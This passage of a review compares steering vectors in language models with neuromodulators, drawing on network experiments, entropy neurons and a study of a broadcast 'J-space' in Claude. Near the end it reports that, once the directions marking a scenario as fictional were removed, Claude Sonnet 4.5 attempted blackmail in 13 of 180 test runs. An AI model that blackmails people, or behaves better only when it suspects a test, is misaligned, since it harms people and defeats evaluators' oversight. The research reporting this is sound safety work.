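In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues applied the same idea to recurrent networks of 200 units, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory. The networks received either a pulse or no pulse and had to output 1, 0 or −1. The correct outputs were 1 for a pulse and 0 for no pulse with normal weights, and 0 for a pulse and −1 for no pulse when all weights were halved.

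Ten separately trained networks learned both behaviours. It was also enough to multiply the weights of only 10% of the units, only the excitatory units, or only the inhibitory units. The researchers then trained networks on nine behaviours, using either nine levels of the factor or nine separate groups of units. These behaviours are all the possible combinations of three outputs for two stimuli, so the repertoire is small.

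Tsuda and colleagues trained 29 networks to output 1 after a pulse when the factor was 1, and 0 when it was 9. They then tested factors in between, which the networks had not seen in training. The output changed gradually but not evenly, and the factor needed for half the full effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 across networks. Some networks switched abruptly and others slowly, although all had learned the same behaviour at factors 1 and 9. Factors above 9 sometimes produced inappropriate outputs.

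The researchers speculate that differences between circuits might help explain why people respond so differently to psychiatric drugs. They also compared the model with real behaviour. Hungry fruit flies respond to weaker sugar solutions, an effect that dopamine controls. Tsuda and colleagues trained ten networks to imitate fed flies at a factor of 1 and flies starved for two days at a factor of 5. At an untrained factor of 3, the networks behaved much like flies starved for one day. An intermediate setting can give a sensible result without training at that setting, though the results from the 29 networks show that its exact effect is hard to predict.

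The researchers also trained networks that received the context as an additional input, and they acknowledge that such networks can solve the task without weight scaling. They argue that weight scaling withstands noise better. In one of their tests, however, they added noise to all the inputs, including the context cue, but not to the scaling factor, so the comparison favoured scaling.

In an experiment closer to steering, the researchers trained networks with weight scaling, then injected a constant current into the units whose weights had been scaled. This shifted the output towards the other behaviour, even though the networks had never been trained with the current. Injecting the same current into randomly chosen units didn't impair performance. Across 30 networks, the current needed for half the effect didn't correlate significantly with the scaling factor needed, so a network's sensitivity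 to one kind of signal didn't predict its sensitivity to the other.

### A small network that controls a larger one

In these experiments, the researchers chose the factor and kept it constant during each trial. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, let a small network learn what signal to send and change it over time. The larger network's weight matrix is a sum of simple components:

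W = s₁ℓ₁r₁ᵀ + s₂ℓ₂r₂ᵀ + … + s_Kℓ_Kr_Kᵀ

Each component measures the network's activity along one direction, r, and writes the result along another, ℓ. The small network sets the factors s₁ to s_K, each between 0 and 1. With three components and 100 units, three numbers control all 10,000 entries of the weight matrix.

These factors can determine how long the network retains information. In a simplified case with no new input, the share of a component's activity that remains after time t is exp(−(1 − s)t/τ), where τ is the network's time constant. With τ = 10, the share left after 10 time steps is 37% if s = 0, 90% if s = 0.9 and 100% if s = 1. The small network can therefore keep some information while the rest fades.

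Costacurta and colleagues compared their design with ordinary recurrent networks on three tasks:

- **Timing.** The networks measured the interval between two signals and later produced a ramp of the same length. A 100-unit network with a 5-unit controller was more accurate than a 106-unit low-rank network, whose weights are also a sum of a few components but stay fixed. This held for the four trained intervals and for new ones, across ten networks of each kind.
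- **Switching.** The networks reported an angle or its opposite, sometimes from memory. After training on three versions of the task, the researchers froze the 100-unit network and retrained only its 20-unit controller on the fourth. It learned the new version more consistently than a low-rank network with retrained input weights, even though the latter had more parameters to adjust.
- **Finding an element.** The networks received a position and then 25 random integers, and had to output the integer at that position. Modulated networks succeeded, while ordinary recurrent networks with the same number of parameters largely failed.

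In the third task, the larger network also sent information back to its controller. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network introduced in 1997, did about as well as this network. An LSTM already uses learned factors to control what it keeps and forgets, and Costacurta and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce their network's behaviour. The experiments are good evidence for learned multiplicative control, but not that the biological version is better than existing designs.

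### Compensating for damaged weights

A single number can also help a network cope with damage. Luca, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks*, studied networks whose units communicate in spikes and whose weights drift because of wear or radiation. A context signal c, between 0 and 1, measured the overall amount of damage. In one version, it changed each unit's firing threshold:

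threshold = 1 + pc

Each unit learns its own p or shares one with the units in the same feature map. If p is 0.4 for one unit and −0.4 for another, a signal of c = 0.5 gives thresholds of 1.2 and 0.8. The p values act much like a steering vector with strength c, except that training set the direction and also adjusted the weights. In another version of the network, the signal changed how quickly each unit's voltage responds.

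On CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition task, the damage was random noise added to each weight in proportion to its size. The signal substantially improved accuracy in recurrent networks but gave no significant benefit in feedforward ones, which have no internal loops. When the noise had a standard deviation above 30% of each weight's size, the feedforward networks trained on damaged weights never exceeded 50% accuracy. Recurrent networks that had the extra parameters but were trained without damage did not improve, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the benefit.

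The researchers also simulated radiation damage in recurrent networks that tracked a small moving object. Networks trained on damaged weights without the signal tolerated doses up to about 100 kilorads, while with the signal the tracking error stayed below one pixel up to 600 kilorads.

Luca and colleagues think recurrence matters because it lets the signal correct a disturbed pattern of activity over several time steps. But their feedforward networks also used batch normalisation, which the recurrent layers lacked, and a shorter time constant, so recurrence may not be the only cause. Feedforward networks can still use global signals, as the picture network in FiLM and each pass of a diffusion transformer do. In those systems the signal specifies the task, whereas in Luca and colleagues' networks it gives only the amount of damage, not which weights have changed.

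### Inferring the context

A network can also work out its own signal from its mistakes. Hummos, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts*, built a model called NeuraGEM for tasks in which the context changes without warning. In the simplest task, it predicts the next in a series of noisy numbers whose average switches between 0.2 and 0.8 every 15 to 50 trials. It has 32 recurrent units and two modulatory units. Their activity, Z, changes after each prediction:

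change in Z = −a · (slope of the error with respect to Z) − d · Z

The first term moves Z in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the second lets it slowly decay. The rate a is 0.5, while the corresponding rate for the weights is 0.001. Z can therefore respond quickly when the context changes, while the weights retain what the network has learned about each context.

Hummos and colleagues compared NeuraGEM with conventional recurrent networks trained on short or long stretches of the series. The conventional networks trained on short stretches adapted slowly after each switch. Those trained on long stretches did nearly as well as an ideal statistical method under familiar conditions, but when blocks were longer, they reacted around the usual switch time as if a switch had occurred. NeuraGEM had lower errors with new block lengths, new averages and more noise. But it kept adjusting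 Z during these tests, while the other networks' weights were frozen, so part of its advantage comes from learning during the test.

The researchers also compared a multiplicative version, in which Z scaled the recurrent units' inputs, with an additive version, in which Z was an extra input. Both produced broadly similar behaviour and a clear internal representation of the context. The multiplicative version mostly used the same units in both contexts, while the additive version used largely separate groups.

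This may not be a general difference between multiplication and addition. In the additive version, the network learned its connections from Z to the recurrent units, while in the multiplicative version those connections were random and fixed, and the network had to learn around them. It succeeded, so the original form of a signal may matter little if the receiving network can adapt to it.

A learned signal can also track the wrong thing. In another task, the model predicted events in short "stories" that followed one of two patterns. When the patterns alternated with every story, Z tracked an irrelevant random event and the model learned poorly. People also struggled with this order, but conventional recurrent networks did well.

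### From small networks to language models

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 units in its MLP blocks alone, about 1,500 times as many as the networks used by Tsuda and colleagues. Costacurta and colleagues tested networks of up to around 100 units and list this as a limitation. The small networks also learned only a few behaviours, with a correct output specified for each setting. A language model uses the same weights for a wide range of skills, and these experiments don't show whether scaling all the weights together would change one skill without damaging others. Halving the weights of an existing model would probably just make it worse, because it was never trained to perform a second function at that setting.

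Diffusion transformers are better evidence about scale, because they show that a deep transformer can learn to use a modulatory signal in every block. Building this into a language model would require a fairly small change, since models such as Llama already multiply each normalised activation by a fixed list of factors. Developers could compute those factors from a control input instead.

The training data would be a bigger obstacle. A diffusion model's training set comes with labels for the images, and the training procedure sets the noise level, so both control inputs are known for every example. To train a language model with a setting for caution, developers would need to label how cautious each example is, and the model could also link the setting to other traits that correlate with those labels. If cautious examples tended to be longer, for instance, the setting might also control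 length.

A less demanding option is to train an existing model with a steering vector switched on, as Stickland and colleagues did to reduce side effects. The results of Tsuda and colleagues suggest that developers should then test intermediate strengths separately, because networks that behave alike at the lowest and highest strengths can differ greatly in between. Most broader proposals for neuromodulation in AI remain untested at scale. For example, *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, a 2025 review by Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, presents neuromodulation as a way to build more adaptable AI but illustrates its ideas with a simple task of responding to some signals and ignoring others.

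## How far does the comparison with neuromodulation hold?

A steering vector and a neuromodulator are each a single, simple signal that changes the responses of many units while the network's connections stay the same. The comparison is much weaker for how the signal is made, received and regulated. In these respects, a steering vector is more like a drug, although it usually follows a direction that the model already uses. Language models also produce some broad signals themselves, but the best-studied ones either adjust only the final output or mainly carry content.

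### Point by point

| | Steering vector | Neuromodulator |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A person outside the network | Cells inside the animal |
| What decides a unit's response | The weights it also uses for text | Receptors, which are separate from its ordinary inputs |
| Operation | Addition | Changes in excitability, gain and the strength of synapses |
| Duration | As long as someone adds it, plus traces in stored keys and values and in the text | A few hundred milliseconds to minutes, sometimes days |
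| Feedback | None unless a developer builds it | Autoreceptors, reuptake and other neuromodulators |
| Larger doses | The effect grows, levels off, and then the text breaks down | The effect grows and levels off, depending on the state of the circuit |
| Several signals at once | Vectors added at one layer merge into a single vector | They share channels inside cells and affect one another's release |
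| History of the receivers | Training without the added vector | Evolution with the signal present |

Developers could remove some of these differences fairly easily, for example by making a vector fade over time. Clamping already adjusts its strength to the input.

Steering and neuromodulation also don't divide neatly into addition and gain. The crab neuropeptides let extra current into a neuron, which is closer to addition than to multiplication. A large steering vector also reduces the gain on the rest of the activation, because of normalisation.

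### Receptors and weights

The difference in how units receive the signal is harder to remove. Suppose someone adds two steering vectors, v₁ and v₂, at strengths α₁ and α₂. Ignoring normalisation, the input to a unit with weights w shifts by

α₁(w·v₁) + α₂(w·v₂)

For a neuron exposed to two neuromodulators at concentrations c₁ and c₂, a rough equivalent is

r₁c₁ + r₂c₂

where r₁ and r₂ measure how strongly the neuron's receptors respond to each chemical. The two sums have the same form, and the biology partly supports this simplification. In *Ann Kennedy explains the theoretical neuroscience of survival behaviors* (Middlebrooks, 2025), an interview, Kennedy points out that animals have hundreds of G protein-coupled receptors, but most of them end up changing the amount of cyclic AMP inside the cell.

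But r₁ and r₂ can change without any change in w. A neuron can become more sensitive to serotonin while its connections to other neurons stay the same. Kennedy describes the brain as having "not one weight matrix but many", one for each channel of communication. A steering vector has no channel of its own. A unit with weights (1, 0) receives the same input from a steering vector of (1, 0) as from text that raises the first entry by 1, so it responds to both in the same way.

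Separate receptors also make it easier for evolution to adjust a signal. Kennedy explains that a copy of a receptor gene can change while the original keeps working. The new receptor can then appear in other cells, or respond at a different threshold or speed. Some serotonin receptors, for example, have little effect unless serotonin stays bound for a while, so they filter out brief fluctuations.

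The closest artificial equivalent to neuromodulation is a network trained with feature-wise modulation. Its learned connections from the control signal serve as receptors, and training can adjust them without changing the weights that process the main input.

### Is a steering vector more like a drug?

Drugs and steering vectors both come from outside the system, and whoever gives them decides the dose and timing. Both might therefore have side effects because a crude signal reaches targets that aren't adapted to it.

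MIT's Picower Institute explains why drugs are cruder than natural neuromodulators. Both reach millions of cells, but natural neuromodulators have precise effects because the right neurons have the right receptors and the brain releases each chemical at particular times and places. A drug such as Prozac, which blocks reuptake, raises a neuromodulator's overall level, and this may be too coarse.

Steven Flavell's laboratory studied serotonin receptors in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and six such receptors. The researchers knocked out every combination of the six (64, counting the intact worm) and measured a food-seeking behaviour that depends on serotonin. They also mapped which neurons had which receptors and recorded the neurons' activity during serotonin release. The receptors had distinct functions, both alone and together, so a drug aimed at one could have different effects depending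 on the others.

Another Picower study shows that timing matters. Mriganka Sur's laboratory gave mice water for pushing a lever after a high tone and a puff of air for pushing it after a low one. Expected outcomes produced a small burst of noradrenaline, while unexpected ones produced a much larger release in specific brain regions. The mice then changed their behaviour on the task. A drug that kept noradrenaline high all day would presumably make these bursts stand out less.

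Ordinary steering lacks this precision because it adds the same vector whether or not it is needed at the current token. Two of the methods for reducing side effects are more selective, since conditional steering acts only in certain cases and the other method steers only a few attention heads. Both did better than ordinary steering in most tests, which fits the Picower explanation.

The drug comparison fails in other ways. Most importantly, the layers that a steering vector acts on have had some chance to adapt to it, because a difference-of-means vector comes from the model's own activations. Claude's activity along the "desperate" direction, for example, rises when it reads a desperate email, even without steering, so later layers could have learned to respond to that direction. But they haven't been trained with the same push at every token, sometimes much larger than normal. Steering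 is more like an injection of adrenaline, which the body also makes, than a dose of a foreign chemical.

Prozac is also a poor model for adding a vector. Prozac blocks reuptake, which in the simplest case multiplies whatever the brain releases. If it doubles the level, then levels of 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 2 and 6, which keeps the pattern over time. Adding 2 instead gives 2, 3 and 5, so there is a signal even when the brain released nothing. The counterpart of Prozac would be multiplying the activation's existing component along a direction. Adding a vector is closer to a drug that activates receptors directly.

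Brains also adapt to drugs, for example when autoreceptors lose sensitivity, but a model with fixed weights doesn't adapt to a steering vector from one conversation to the next. Something like adaptation can occur if developers train the model with the vector switched on, as has been done with persona vectors.

Finally, researchers can add a steering vector at an exact layer and position and measure it there. But Flavell still needs new experiments to find out where released serotonin goes, how quickly it arrives and how long it stays.

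### Neuromodulators as context signals

Kennedy, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Scripps Research Institute, calls neuromodulators and neuropeptides "almost like a context signal", meaning that they change a network's activity to suit a condition such as hunger or isolation.

In particular cases, experiments give good evidence that a neuromodulatory signal causes a change in behavior. Hungry mice release neuropeptide Y (NPY) and largely ignore long-lasting pain, such as that from an inflamed paw. Kennedy reports that hunger no longer suppresses the response to pain if researchers block NPY. Inhibiting the neurons that carry the NPY receptor in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem area that relays pain signals, has the same effect as hunger.

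Kennedy and her collaborators also built a simple simulated agent to work out where hunger acts. Hunger could block the incoming pain signal, change how the agent weighs pain against other needs, or suppress the response. The agent behaved like the mice only when hunger blocked the input. With the other two mechanisms, pain persisted and the agent eventually responded to it.

Experiments on the neuropeptide tachykinin 2 gave similar evidence. Mice kept alone produce more of it and become more anxious and aggressive. Blocking the increase made isolated mice behave like mice kept in groups. Raising the peptide in particular brain areas of group-housed mice could produce anxiety without aggression, or aggression without anxiety.

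These examples also suggest that natural signals may seem more precise than steering partly because of how we count side effects. NPY reduces pain, lowers fertility and delays puberty. The last two would count as side effects if the only goal were to reduce pain, but all three changes make sense for a starving animal, and evolution selected them together. A developer who steers a model selects one behaviour and gets other changes along with it. Even so, neuromodulators leave a great deal intact. Kennedy notes, for example, that socially isolated animals don't forget how to recognise objects.

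Her work also suggests a more specific similarity. Acetylcholine makes some neurons in the cortex easier to excite and others harder to excite, so their firing thresholds spread out. A steering vector also raises some thresholds and lowers others. If thresholds start with a standard deviation of 1 and a vector shifts them by independent amounts with a standard deviation of α, the standard deviation becomes √(1 + α²), or about 1.4 for α = 1 and 3.2 for α = 3.

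In a model by Kennedy's colleague Richard Gast, more variation among excitatory neurons allowed richer activity but weakened the stable states useful for working memory. With too much variation, some neurons fired constantly and others never fired, so neither group contributed to the computation. Something similar might contribute to the damage from strong steering, although a network of spiking neurons is very different from a transformer.

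Kennedy's description fits trained modulatory networks better than steering, because those networks learn how to respond to each setting of the signal. She also leaves open how many dimensions the brain's control signals have, so the experiments don't show that a single number can describe any of them.

### Two proposals for artificial neuromodulators

Li, Xu and Kane (2025), in *Neuro-Vesicles*, argue that scaling and shifting activations misses what neuromodulation is. In their view, the signal should be a system of its own, with its own location and lifetime, running alongside the network. They imagine "vesicles", packets that each carry a vector. A packet goes through five stages:

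1. A part of the network emits it, with a probability that depends on local activity and error.
2. It moves along the network's connections.
3. It may or may not dock where it arrives.
4. If it docks, it changes the activations, weights, learning rule or memory there.
5. It expires after a limited time.

The average number of packets at one place then follows

next amount = current amount + emission − δ · current amount + net arrivals

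where δ is the share that disappears at each step. With an emission of 1 per step, δ = 0.2 and no movement, the amount settles at 5. Five steps after emission stops, it has fallen to about 1.6. A steering vector has no such build-up or decay.

The criticism is right about when and where the signal arrives, but it is less informative about what the signal does there. The paper's own simple example for activations is feature-wise modulation. According to the paper, many short-lived packets would also be equivalent to existing methods. The comparison with biology is loose too, because neuromodulators often spread through the fluid between cells instead of following the connections.

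Li, Xu and Kane call their paper "theory-heavy and experiment-light", and it reports no results. We therefore don't know whether packets would do better than, say, ordinary modulation whose strength fades over time. This would be a natural first comparison because fading modulation would be much simpler to build than packets.

Li, Milling and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, are mainly concerned with learning. They propose neuromodulation as a "third axis of learning" alongside neural activity and changes in synapses. Their general rule is

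change in weight ∝ f(activity before the synapse, activity after it) · M

where M is the modulatory signal. If f is 0.2, the weight changes in proportion to 0.2 when M = 1 and not at all when M = 0. A network could then learn quickly in some situations and protect what it knows in others. Steering changes how a model behaves while its weights stay fixed, so this proposal covers a different part of what neuromodulators do.

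The paper calls its framework a "conceptual draft" and includes no experiments. One formula, meant to protect some weights from change, also needs correcting because it multiplies the whole updated weight by a factor between learning steps. If a weight is 2, the update is −0.1 and the factor is 0.5, the weight falls to 0.95. Multiplying only the update, as another formula in the paper does, would protect the weight by leaving it at 1.95.

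Earlier studies have tested parts of the idea in small networks. The paper cites one from 2017 in which a diffusing signal prevented simple networks from forgetting old tasks. But Li, Milling and colleagues say the main practical questions are still open, including how many signals are enough, how they should interact, when they should be active and whether they help with large real-world datasets.

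### Signals that regulate a model's confidence

Some language models already contain units that act on every possible next word at once. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", units in the last MLP block that change the model's confidence but rarely change which word it favours.

Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, after which the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token. Some directions in the activation have almost no effect on these scores. An entropy neuron writes mostly along those directions, which makes the activation longer. Normalisation then shrinks the whole activation, including the parts that do affect the scores.

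Suppose a model rescales its final activation to length 1, then multiplies the first and second entries by ten to get the scores for two words. The third entry affects the scores only by changing the activation's length before rescaling. If the activation is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, so the scores are 6 and 8, and the second word has a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third entry, the length becomes 13 and the scores fall to 2.3 and 3.1. The second word is still more likely, but its probability drops to 68%.

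To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity, with and without letting the normalisation respond. Preventing the response made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it substantially changed the effect of fixing six entropy neurons, and in some cases removed most of it. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

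The model seems to use these neurons to limit its confidence. When GPT-2 Small was given the same 100 tokens twice, its predictions became very confident the second time. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activity from the first time made the predictions up to 70% less spread out, so the neuron had been limiting that confidence. Switching off the attention heads that detect repetition greatly reduced the neuron's activity. The model is therefore regulating itself, but this isn't feedback like that of autoreceptors, because the neuron doesn't respond to its own effect.

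Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which move the predictions towards or away from the words' overall frequencies. These neurons change the scores directly, so their effect is closer to addition than to the gain effect of entropy neurons.

Entropy neurons resemble neuromodulators in that they send a simple signal from inside the network that reaches all of GPT-2's 50,257 token scores. Training also seems to have kept a few directions free for this signal. But the signal acts after nearly all the processing is done, much like sampling temperature, so it doesn't meet the full definition of a global control signal. The study also measured confidence indirectly, and the effects varied between models.

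### Broadcasting inside a language model

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for something with the same function in Claude.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change in a given layer's activation would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Combining the result with the unembedding gives the direction that, on average, most increases a particular token's score at the current position or a later one. They call the combinations of a few such directions (usually up to 25) the J-space.

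To test whether different parts of the model can use the same direction, they replaced the "France" direction with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. If the direction is broadcast, the answers should all change to fit China, and in this example they did. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts whose directions were only weakly active before the swap.

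The model's weights also seem to amplify these directions more than others. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified them about ten times as much as random directions. This is partly expected, because the method selects directions with a large average effect on later output. The researchers also note that they measured each direction by itself, and that the amplification may differ when other information is present.

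Better evidence comes from the attention heads that carry J-space content between positions. Switching off the top 1% of these heads lowered the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off randomly chosen heads didn't lower it. Switching off the top heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so the damage was fairly specific.

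This is good evidence of broadcast, but the model mostly broadcasts content. "France" gives later layers a subject to work with, whereas a neuromodulator changes how neurons handle whatever they receive. The J-space also has one direction for every token, so it is far from a simple signal. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude doesn't use the J-space for most of what it does, including fluent writing, grammar and recalling simple facts. In one test, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the language Claude named when asked about a Spanish passage, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish.

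Some J-space content acts more like a context signal. In a blackmail test, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which reflect the model's recognition that the situation isn't real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs without this change, but did so in 13 runs with it. A few directions therefore affected how the model responded to the whole scenario.

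Gurnee and colleagues also split concept vectors, made much like difference-of-means steering vectors, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of each vector's variance. When they rescaled both parts to the same size and used them to change which item the model named, the inside part succeeded in 59% of trials and the outside part in 5%. So the model may have something like receptors for a small part of such a vector. But the test covered naming concepts, and a vector for mood or caution might work differently.

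The J-space doesn't hold a slow, lasting state either. When Claude read lists of words, the concept of animals stayed active throughout a block of animal words, but new content displaced it within a few words of a switch to another category. The effect of a neuromodulator, by contrast, can outlast the event that triggered its release. Claude's emotion vectors also mostly follow the current passage, so neither study has found a lasting mood like one a neuromodulator can produce.

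Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim to have found the brain's workspace in a language model. They found no clearly separate specialised processes, and the broadcast runs forward through the layers instead of around recurrent loops.

Outside checks of Anthropic's study are still limited. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the study. According to their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Anthropic's report was still changing during their discussions, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's own tests of Claude.
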